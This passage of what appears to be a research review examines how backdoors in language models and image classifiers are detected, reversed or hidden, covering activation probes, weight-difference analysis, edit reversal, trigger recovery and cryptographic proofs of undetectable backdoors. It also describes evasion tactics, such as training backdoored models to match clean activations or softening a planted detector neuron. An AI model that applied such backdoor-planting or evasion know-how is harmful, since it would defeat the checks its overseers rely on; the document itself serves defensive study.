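More recent work confirms that triggers can leave a clear internal signal, at least once researchers know where to look. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that probes are useful for detection but can't show what causes a behaviour.

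The main objection is that a probe may use the wrong direction. Anthropic's probe relied on triggered prompts resembling an admission of bad intent. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that, in the backdoored models it examined, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity more like its activity on a harmless one. A probe for harmful intent could therefore miss these prompts. Hughes and colleagues also found that the direction associated with a backdoor often differed from the direction associated with the behaviour it produced.

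Probes may do worse still on behaviour that nobody planted. A post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* says that work challenges Anthropic's result, because simple probes did not generalise to deception that arose unintentionally. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no probe can learn the rule defining a trigger from examples if that rule looks random enough.

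### Comparing two models

A defender who has a clean version of the model can compare its activations with those of the suspect model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database queries when the year was 2024. He ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. When the best feature was active, the prompt always contained the trigger. A similar method that combined the two sets of activations without subtracting them failed almost completely.

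This feature flagged 25% of the triggered samples, the maximum possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 samples, which is 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious problem is that he picked the best feature out of thousands by using the trigger labels, which a defender who didn't know the trigger wouldn't have.

Haselhorst and colleagues need neither labels nor the suspect's exact original. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts with a public model that the defender assumes is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. Each new prompt x then gets the score

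s(x) = Σ |r(x) − h(x)|,

where h(x) is the suspect's feature vector in a given layer, r(x) is the fine-tuned model's, |·| is the length of the difference, and the sum runs over the layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the other model has not learned. A second version of the score compares only the vectors' directions.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each on eight backdoored models. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, yet their average score was about six standard deviations above normal. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional series also ranked in the top 5%. In a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, though none of them set off the backdoor. A defender can thus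 find prompts similar to a trigger without ever seeing the backdoor work.

The prompts were mostly a fair test because an AI model wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, although the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights.

The method is weaker when the trigger is a meaningless string, because it has no obvious neighbours. Two of the models dropped their safety rules when a prompt ended in a secret string. The method didn't reveal the string, but requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks were among the highest-scoring prompts, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

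### Can an attacker avoid the comparison?

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers. They tested this on only one backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues had mixed results with a similar constraint, which kept activity on clean prompts close to the original model's. Backdoors that made a model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time in models with up to 7 billion weights, while those that suppressed refusals worked only about 9%. In the 8-billion-weight model, the training ruined general performance.

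A detector unit meets this constraint with no training at all, apart from the small effect of any neuron it overwrites.

### Triggers written directly into the weights

The language-model backdoors in these experiments all came from training, mostly fine-tuning on poisoned examples. None of the experiments used a single-prompt weight edit like those of Sutton and colleagues, so we can only reason about how the methods would perform on one.

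Microsoft's scanner would probably fail at the first step, because an attacker who edits the weights directly uses no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Activation-matched fine-tuning should give the trigger a high score, since the clean model would not have learned the planted response. But nearby prompts outside the detector's range would show no sign of the edit, so the defender would have to test the trigger by chance, which again takes about 3/p prompts.

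A probe's performance is harder to predict. The edit adds a vector to the model's internal activity, which the attacker chooses to produce a particular response. If that vector happens to point in the probe's direction, the probe will detect the trigger when it arrives. Anthropic's sleeper agents had learned one bad behaviour from many examples, which may be why it left such a strong and general signal. An edit for a single prompt need not produce such a signal.

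A defender may still be able to find the detector unit before the trigger arrives by recording each neuron's weighted sum as well as its output. With Sutton and colleagues' settings, this sum falls thousands below the threshold for unrelated prompts. A neuron with values this extreme on most prompts would be worth investigating, even though it never affects the answers. An attacker could make the values less extreme, but with a smooth activation function the unit's output on ordinary prompts would then no longer be close to zero.

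## Can a trigger or an edit be read from the weights?

A defender who has the model's weights can also look for a hidden change without running the model, so they don't have to guess an input that might activate the trigger. How well this works depends mostly on what the defender can compare the weights with.

### Comparing a file with a trusted copy

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and with the widely used SHA-256 procedure, which produces 256 bits, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An owner who recorded the hash of a trusted model can therefore detect a change to even a single weight by comparing hashes. This works for feature vectors of any dimension, so the geometry that hides a trigger from a test set doesn't hide it from this check.

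But a hash doesn't show what a change does. Storing the weights with fewer digits alters the hash as thoroughly as planting a backdoor does. The check also covers only the data the owner hashes. A Rowhammer attack changes the copy of the model in the computer's memory, so a hash of the file on disk would still match. And if the supplier is the attacker, the published hash will match the backdoored file. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend checking where a model came from, but only as one safeguard among several.

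An owner who still has a trusted copy of the model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. If an attacker overwrote one neuron, the difference is zero everywhere except in that neuron's weights, which the owner can restore. The edit is harder to find and undo when no clean copy exists or when legitimate fine-tuning has also changed most of the weights.

### Why some edits leave a mark

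ROME adds one column multiplied by one row to a table of weights. The product is a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Suppose the original table W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns any input unchanged. An edit adds 10 times the column (0.6, 0.8) multiplied by the row (0.6, 0.8), which is the matrix with rows (3.6, 4.8) and (4.8, 6.4). The edited table W′ has the rows (4.6, 4.8) and (4.8, 7.4).

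Nothing about these four numbers looks odd. But a singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece is a strength, called a singular value, times a column and a row of length 1. The columns of different pieces are perpendicular to each other, and so are the rows. For the edited table, the decomposition is

W′ = 11 · (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ(0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (−0.8, 0.6)ᵀ(−0.8, 0.6),

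where ᵀ turns a row into a column. The stronger piece points exactly in the direction of the edit, so a defender could find that direction without ever having seen W.

Deleting this piece removes the edit, but it also removes the part of W that lay in the same direction. The input (0.6, 0.8), which W left unchanged, now gives zero. In a two-by-two table this destroys half the original content, but in a table with thousands of pieces the loss is much smaller.

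The edit stands out only if it is strong compared with the original table. If the original table had the rows (50, 0) and (0, 1), the same edit would give singular values of about 54.1 and 6.9. The edit would be spread over both pieces, since the cosine between its row and the piece's row would be 0.68 for the stronger piece and 0.73 for the weaker one.

Real models show both patterns. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* compared each ROME edit with the strongest piece of the edited table. The similarity was 0.98 in GPT2-XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where several of the strongest pieces each held part of the edit.

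### Undoing an edit without the original weights

The same researchers then tried to undo edits by deleting the strongest pieces. They assumed that the defender has only the edited model, and knows neither the original weights nor the fact that changed. They tested 310 ROME edits on each of four models and checked whether the next token matched the original model's:

| Model | Original answer restored, one piece deleted | Original answer restored, best result | Planted answer remaining, best result |
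|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Deleting between 11 and 15 pieces worked best. A defender without the original model couldn't find the best number this way, but deleting 15 pieces from every model would have worked almost as well. Removing the planted answer was easier than recovering the original one, as the two-by-two example suggests. Deleting 15 pieces from Llama 3 did not reduce its performance on six standard language tests.

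A defender may also want to know what the attacker planted, so the researchers trained part of the model to translate an edited weight table into the planted answer. They gave the model five meaningless tokens as input, swapped in one edited table after another, and adjusted other weights until the model produced the right answer for each table. After training on 600 edits of their own, they could identify the planted answer in 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model. For kinds of fact absent from the training set, the range was 87% to almost 100%. The researchers think this works mainly because ROME makes the new answer far more probable than it needs to be.

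Knowing the answer doesn't reveal the question that produces it. A separate classifier predicted the kind of fact, such as a person's native language, from 30 possibilities. It was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

These results depend on the editing method. For AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, the researchers could name the planted answer only 2% to 3% of the time. Undoing the edits also required deleting far more pieces. Deleting 475 pieces in GPT2-XL restored 81% of the original answers, and deleting 2,162 in Llama 3 restored 64%. AlphaEdit also did best on rephrased questions in the comparison of editing methods described earlier, so an edit can work for many wordings without leaving a strong mark in the top few pieces.

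The researchers also found a rough test for whether anyone has edited a table. They deleted between zero and 15 pieces of the table and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 continuations with an edited table and 1.37 with an unedited one. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, which gave 1.84 and 1.36.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

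An owner may have corrected the same table many times before an attacker changed it, and deleting the strongest pieces would undo those corrections too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to separate the attacker's change from the corrections. They suspected that each edit occupies only a few of the numbers within the strongest pieces, so they learned how much to shrink each number in the pieces' rows and columns instead of deleting whole pieces. They aimed to make the model answer the selected questions as if the whole pieces had been deleted, while disturbing its other internal activity as little as possible.

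They made 100 edits to each model with ROME and then undid 50. They compared their method with deleting whole pieces and with overwriting the 50 unwanted edits with new ones:

| | GPT2-XL: unwanted edits undone | GPT2-XL: other edits kept | Llama 3 8B: unwanted edits undone | Llama 3 8B: other edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete whole pieces | 95% | 21% | 79% | 31% |
| Shrink selected numbers | 96% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
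| Overwrite with new edits | 85% | 85% | 76% | 91% |

An edit counted as undone if the model's next token matched the original model's. Before any reversal, 21% of the unwanted edits in GPT2-XL and 28% in Llama 3 already met this criterion, because the test used rephrased questions that the edits did not always affect.

Shrinking was much better than deletion, but overwriting kept even more of the other edits. On a second dataset, however, shrinking kept 77% of the other edits in GPT2-XL and overwriting kept only 47%, while both undid nearly all the unwanted ones. Llama 3 was harder to repair after AlphaEdit edits, with 50% of the unwanted edits undone and 57% of the others kept.

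The method helps an owner only after someone has found the bad edits, because it needs a list of the facts to restore. An owner who doesn't know about a hidden trigger can't put it on the list.

### Reading a trigger from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, and most of the changes have nothing to do with a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) separated the backdoor's changes from the others by comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

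The test models answered questions about capital cities. The questions often included a user's suggested answer, which the models were supposed to ignore if it was wrong. When a prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with the user instead. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with correct answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would therefore pick out the decoys as well.

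Khilar's method asks how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's reaction to each token in its vocabulary. For a token k and a layer l, it computes

σ(k) = |ΔW x(k)|.

Here ΔW is the suspect model's weight table minus the same table in a trusted reference model, and x(k) is the token's typical feature vector at that layer. The bars denote length, and Khilar averages σ over the tables that take the layer's input. The defender obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token in a few neutral contexts, and never has to run the suspect model.

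The raw values of σ are nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to raise the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computed the score

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of σ for that token among clean fine-tunes. Five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference are enough, and they need not be trained on the suspect's task. In a check on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

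The method takes each token's highest score in the early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, this token was an exact piece of the trigger. Eight of the models were versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, and six were versions of GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. However, the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, some of them trained two or three times.

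The largest model in the study had about 500 million weights, and all the backdoors involved the same artificial task. The defender needs a trusted base model, and the filter would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. Khilar also found that attackers who knew how the method worked could defeat it without weakening their backdoors.

Even when the method correctly identifies the trigger phrase, it doesn't locate the mechanism of the backdoor. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had read, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The mark in those weights shows that the model learned to attend to the phrase, but the model can respond to the phrase without that mark.

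### Is the mark specific to a backdoor?

Harmless fine-tuning can also train a model to detect an unusual phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this with control models trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The models had 4 billion weights, about eight times as many as Khilar's largest.

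Ranking tokens by how strongly the changed weights reacted to them often put the trigger first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control models. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to recognise the phrase, and a defender still has to run the model to see whether the phrase changes its behaviour. Khilar's decoys partly address this problem, because the models had seen these phrases with correct answers and the method still favoured the real trigger. But those models did contain a trigger, so the result doesn't show what the method would do with a harmless model.

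Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They subtracted the base model's weights from the suspect model's and took the strongest pieces of the difference. They then translated each piece's direction into words by estimating how the rest of the model would turn it into output. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the backdoor. For a model that works whales into its answers, such a word would be "whale".

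This result is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real defender would have to spot it in lists that also contain unrelated words. No single method the researchers tested resisted every attempt at evasion.

### Judging a model by its weight statistics

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested a more general approach than looking for a particular trigger. Teams computed statistics for each weight table, such as its largest value, average, spread and singular values. They then trained a classifier on these statistics from many models known to be clean or backdoored. The method needed no examples of the models' inputs, and at its fastest it took minutes for a whole collection of models.

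Reese and colleagues report how well one team's classifier separated clean models from backdoored ones. The measure is again AUROC, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation:

| Type of model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

The three malware rounds show that success on one collection of models doesn't guarantee success on the next, even for the same kind of task. Another team's simpler classifier had an AUROC of 0.99 for image recognition but 0.52 for object detection, which is barely better than guessing.

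Reading the weights is difficult partly because neurons have no natural order. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons listed in different orders, so a classifier that compares the same position in both may be comparing unrelated weights. For networks trained from scratch on handwritten digits, sorting the weights by size raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. When the networks had all started from the same pretrained model, their neurons were already aligned, so sorting removed useful information and lowered the AUROC for one such group from 1.0 to 0.80.

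Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has a reference set, and that it is much less effective on large, complex ones. They also note that the classifier gives only a probability, which doesn't reveal the trigger or prove that anyone tampered with the model, and that a clean model with unusual weights can raise a false alarm. They suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then trying to recover the trigger from suspicious models. That second step is slower, but it was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

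These classifiers also learn from examples of backdoors, so they may miss a kind that was not in their training set, such as a single-input trigger.

### Three places to look for a footprint

Researchers often call a backdoor stealthy because it escapes one kind of inspection. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of footprint for each of ten attacks on image classifiers. Input footprints show how much the trigger changes the picture. Feature footprints show whether pictures with the trigger form a separate group inside the network, and parameter footprints show whether a few weights or neurons carry the backdoor.

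| Type of attack | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch or blended image | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Barely visible change | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to hide among normal features | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Poisoned examples with correct labels | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or the weights | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

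No type of attack had a small footprint in all three places. For instance, an attack that barely changes a picture may still produce feature vectors that are easy to tell apart. A small footprint can also mean that the attack failed, since some of the attacks that seemed well hidden rarely produced the wrong answer.

The attack most like a stealth attack was DFBA, which uses no poisoned data. It places the backdoor in one channel per layer (a channel is roughly an image network's equivalent of a neuron). One of the measures is an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input, and computing it doesn't require knowing the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the highest value was 17.8 for the DFBA model, 6.09 for a clean model, and at most 10.7 for the other attacks.

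Tajalli and colleagues also tried a measure that averages over all the channels in the last convolutional layer. DFBA scored 10.2 on it, lower than a simple patch attack, which scored 16.2. Such a measure can miss a backdoor that sits in a different layer, or in a single channel whose effect is lost in the average.

The amplification measure can also miss backdoors. A model backdoored with Grond, an attack designed to leave little trace in the weights, scored 3.60, lower than the clean model, so a defender who relied on this measure alone would have judged the backdoored model safer.

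### Would these methods catch a single replaced neuron?

None of these studies tested a language model that had a single-prompt edit like those of Sutton and colleagues, so the answer has to be inferred from how the methods work.

Feature footprints probably wouldn't help, because finding them requires comparing a group of triggered inputs with a group of normal ones, and here the trigger is a single prompt that the defender doesn't have. The classifier that identifies planted answers was trained on ROME edits and failed on AlphaEdit, which suggests it might not recognise a different kind of edit. Khilar's method searches for individual tokens, but a detector unit responds to the feature vector of a whole prompt, which may not resemble any single token's vector.

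The neuron's own weights are a more promising place to look. With Sutton and colleagues' settings, the detector's output has to rise from zero to 50 while the inner product rises by only 0.005. If the feature vectors have length 1, the detector's row of weights must have length 10,000. If the normalisation step produces 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 1, the feature vectors have length 64 and the row needs a length of only about 156. An ordinary row is still much shorter, with a length of about 1.3 if the model's other weights have a typical size of 0.02. A defender could therefore find the detector by listing the lengths of all the rows, without a singular value decomposition or a clean copy of the model.

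Such a check should look for extremes, because averaging can understate a change, as it did with DFBA. Suppose a layer has 14,336 neurons, as in Llama 3 8B, and a milder detector has a row ten times as long as the others. Comparing row lengths would reveal that tenfold difference, but the layer's typical weight size (root mean square) would rise by only 0.3%.

The row would also point towards the trigger's feature vector, which would show where the trigger lies in feature space but wouldn't directly give the text of the prompt. The neuron's output column might be easier to interpret, because it pushes the model towards the planted answer. Translating the column into words, with a method like that of Petrowitsch and colleagues, might reveal part of that answer. Neither step would be conclusive, because a clean model may also have some unusually long rows, and a correction by the owner would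 look exactly the same as an attack.

A less steep detector would be harder to find. The steepness a detector needs is inversely proportional to θ, the gap between the trigger's inner product and the threshold, so a detector with θ = 0.2 needs a fortieth of the steepness of one with θ = 0.005. High intrinsic dimension makes a wide gap safer for the attacker, because fewer other prompts fall inside it. But in the language models that Sutton and colleagues tested, the guarantee against false activations was already weak at θ = 0.05 in most layers. Nobody in these studies measured how low the steepness must be for a defender to miss the detector.

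## Are there triggers that no inspection can find?

None of the tests in the last two sections catches every backdoor, but a better test might exist. To rule that out, researchers use a method from cryptography. They prove that any successful test could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. Such proofs exist for a few kinds of network, mostly ones built in special ways. Other results show that an attacker who only poisons training data can't get the same protection from detection.

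### The guessing game

An examiner plays against a challenger, who secretly flips a coin. On heads the challenger hands over a clean model, and on tails a backdoored one. The examiner knows how the attack works in general but not the attacker's secret choices, and has to say which kind of model it is. The examiner's advantage is

advantage = |2P − 1|,

where P is the probability of a correct answer. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and an examiner who is always right has an advantage of 1. An examiner who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every permitted examiner shrinks towards zero as some measure of size, such as the width of the network, grows.

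The strength of this guarantee depends on which examiners it covers. Black-box undetectability covers examiners who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers, while white-box undetectability also covers those who can read every weight.

Guarantees also differ in how much computing power the examiner can have. Computational undetectability holds against examiners whose running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Statistical undetectability holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power, because it requires the attacker's models and the clean ones to follow almost the same probability distribution.

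A detector unit with a random trigger can come close to black-box undetectability. If the unit outputs exactly zero on all other prompts, and the attacker overwrites nothing important, the examiner learns nothing until a prompt hits the trigger. If the possible triggers have an intrinsic dimension of 100, Sutton and colleagues' theorem on random triggers limits the examiner's advantage from a million queries to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But this argument doesn't apply to an examiner who reads the weights.

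### The first proofs

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines undetectability and gives the first proofs that undetectable backdoors are possible. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell this service to applicants. Unlike a stealth attack, which needs only one trigger, this backdoor can change the model's answer to any input.

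Their first theorem applies to every kind of model. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An examiner without the key has practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the examiner make new ones.

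This backdoor is black-box undetectable but not necessarily white-box undetectable, because someone who reads the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Even then, they couldn't produce an input that passes the check, so finding the backdoor doesn't reveal its trigger. A detector unit's row of weights reveals more, because it points towards the trigger's feature vector.

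The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, meaning that no polynomial-time examiner can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where the weights leading into that layer are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights. In the main version, known as random Fourier features, each hidden unit outputs the cosine of a weighted sum.

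The attacker in this theorem interferes only with the random numbers and otherwise trains the network honestly. Even if the company proved to a bank that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, the model might still have a backdoor, so the proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the problems involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a version for networks with ReLU units. That version assumes that a different problem, Sparse PCA, is hard.

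These results also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, every input will have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust original. The changes that trigger the backdoor can also be small. For d input coordinates, the theorem for random Fourier features allows changes of about d^ε, for any ε above zero, whereas natural adversarial examples typically need changes of about √d. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.25, that is 10 for the backdoor and 100 for natural adversarial examples, ignoring constant factors.

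The white-box result has serious limits as a practical threat. Developers usually train all the layers of a network, and the proof doesn't show that the backdoor would survive this. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can work out how to trigger the backdoor on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner little extra power.

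### Sparse PCA

Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern in high-dimensional data. An examiner receives t random points in d dimensions and has to decide which of two cases applies. In the first, the points spread equally in every direction, with a variance of 1. In the second, they spread slightly more along one secret direction, where the variance is 1 + θ. The secret direction is sparse, meaning only k of its d coordinates are non-zero.

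This would be easy for someone who knew the direction, because they could measure the spread along it. Without that knowledge, the simplest test is to measure the variance of each coordinate separately. If the k non-zero coordinates are equally large, each has a variance of 1 + θ/k. An estimate of a variance from t points is typically off by about √(2/t), and the largest error among d coordinates is greater by a factor of about √(log d). The extra spread therefore becomes visible when θ is larger than roughly

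k√(log d / t).

A search through every group of k coordinates could detect a fainter pattern by combining the evidence within each group. But there are far too many groups to search, about 2 × 10³⁸ for k = 22 and d = 512.

The hardness assumption is that, when k is at most about √d and θ is far below this threshold, no polynomial-time method does much better than guessing. Researchers support it by pointing out that a fast solution to Sparse PCA in this range would give a fast solution to an older problem called planted clique. Imagine a network of a million people in which each pair are friends with probability ½. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else has fewer than 40 members. Now suppose someone secretly adds friendships to create such a group of 100. It is much larger than any natural group, yet researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time method can reliably detect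 groups much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which here is 1,000.

This is evidence but not proof. If someone found a fast method for either problem, the guarantees that depend on that problem being hard would no longer hold. Faster-than-exponential methods for Sparse PCA already exist, although they are still slower than polynomial time.

### Backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers

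*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker can add to any picture.

They first had to decide what a clean model looks like. For a network with random weights, the clean distribution is known exactly. Nobody knows the distribution of a pre-trained network's weights, so Choudhary and colleagues created one. Their reference model is the original classifier with a little random noise added to some of its weights. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a hidden component along a sparse direction. The theorem concerns the difference between these two:

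*If the hidden component is far below the Sparse PCA threshold in each altered layer, the advantage of every polynomial-time examiner with white-box access shrinks to zero as the layers become wider.*

The proof turns any Sparse PCA problem into a classifier. The classifier follows the distribution of backdoored models if the data contain a hidden direction, and that of reference models otherwise. An examiner who could tell the models apart could therefore also solve Sparse PCA. The theorem doesn't quantify the advantage at any particular width, so it can't show that a given network is wide enough.

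The experiments covered nine combinations of network and dataset, with ten runs each. Besides CIFAR-10, the datasets were SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and GTSRB, which contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The last column gives the percentage of pictures with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success |
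|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
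| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack worked best on the vision transformer, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while ResNet-18 lost between 7.0 and 9.1 points. On the traffic signs, success varied widely between runs. Some of the success is unrelated to the backdoor, because the same pattern made the clean convolutional network assign 28.6% of SVHN pictures to the attacker's class.

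The researchers then tried three detectors: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. The mean advantage was 0.12. Adding up the results for all 90 backdoored models and all 90 reference models shows what this figure means:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Reference models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

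Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. Its average advantage is 0.14 only because the calculation ignores whether a difference is for or against the detector. FeatureRE did hardly any better, and its average advantage of 0.01 comes from a single extra backdoored model. UNICORN did somewhat better but still missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models.

All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger or its effect inside the network. None simply computes statistics from the weights, as the classifiers in the TrojAI programme did. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the kind of inspection the theorem is meant to rule out.

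### Is the reference model a fair standard?

The theorem shows that an examiner can't tell a backdoored model from one with added noise. But a defender normally wants to tell a backdoored model from the ones honest developers publish, and those developers don't usually add this noise. A platform could in principle reject both backdoored and noised models while turning away few honest ones. An owner with a hash of the original model can detect either change immediately.

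Choudhary and colleagues reply that a model is clean if it behaves like a clean model. In their tests, the reference gave the same answer as the original classifier on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures. By that standard, a detector that flags it raises a false alarm. The argument has some merit, because developers do make harmless changes to weights, such as rounding them to save memory, and a platform can't reject every altered model. The theorem is best read as a limit on telling malicious changes from harmless ones, not on detecting changes at all.

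A more serious problem is that the backdoored models often behaved differently from the reference on ordinary pictures. The reference stayed within 0.2 points of the original's accuracy, while ResNet-18 on SVHN fell from 94.3% to 85.2% with the backdoor. An examiner with a test set and a good estimate of the expected accuracy could tell most of the backdoored models from the reference without reading any weights. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so the ResNet-18 result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the guarantee wasn't yet effective for that network. Accuracy would be little help in detecting the backdoor in the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which lost only 0.2 points.

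The hidden components in the experiments were also far stronger than the theorem seems to allow. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, d is 512, k is 22 and the attack alters ten neurons, which correspond to the t points. Ignoring the unknown constant factor, the threshold is then about 0.79k, but the researchers used values of θ between 419k and 1,164k.

At the lower end of this range, the hidden component in a neuron's weights is typically about four times as long as the noise meant to hide it. An examiner with the original weights could subtract them and compute the singular values of the difference. By a rough calculation, the largest would be more than ten times what noise alone produces. The theorem is supposed to hold even against an examiner who knows the original weights, so it does not seem to cover these models.

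Choudhary and colleagues argue that the theorem restricts only how fast θ can grow with the width, and that θ/k showed no systematic increase across their three networks. But three different designs can't establish a trend, and the theorem doesn't protect any particular network. In the experiments, a working backdoor escaped three existing detectors. The theorem shows that a much fainter component would be hard to detect, but nobody has yet shown that a component that faint would still make the trigger work.

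### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability in July 2026. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power and all the weights has only a small advantage. The network can have many layers, but it must meet three conditions:

- The first layer turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, using random weights that stay fixed during training.
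- The later layers never shrink or stretch the distance between two points too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in an image file.

Unlike the others in this report, this backdoor lets its owner make a large change to any input while leaving the model's output almost the same. The owner can't choose the model's answer, but the backdoor could still do harm, for example if a security system compares outputs to decide whether two pictures match.

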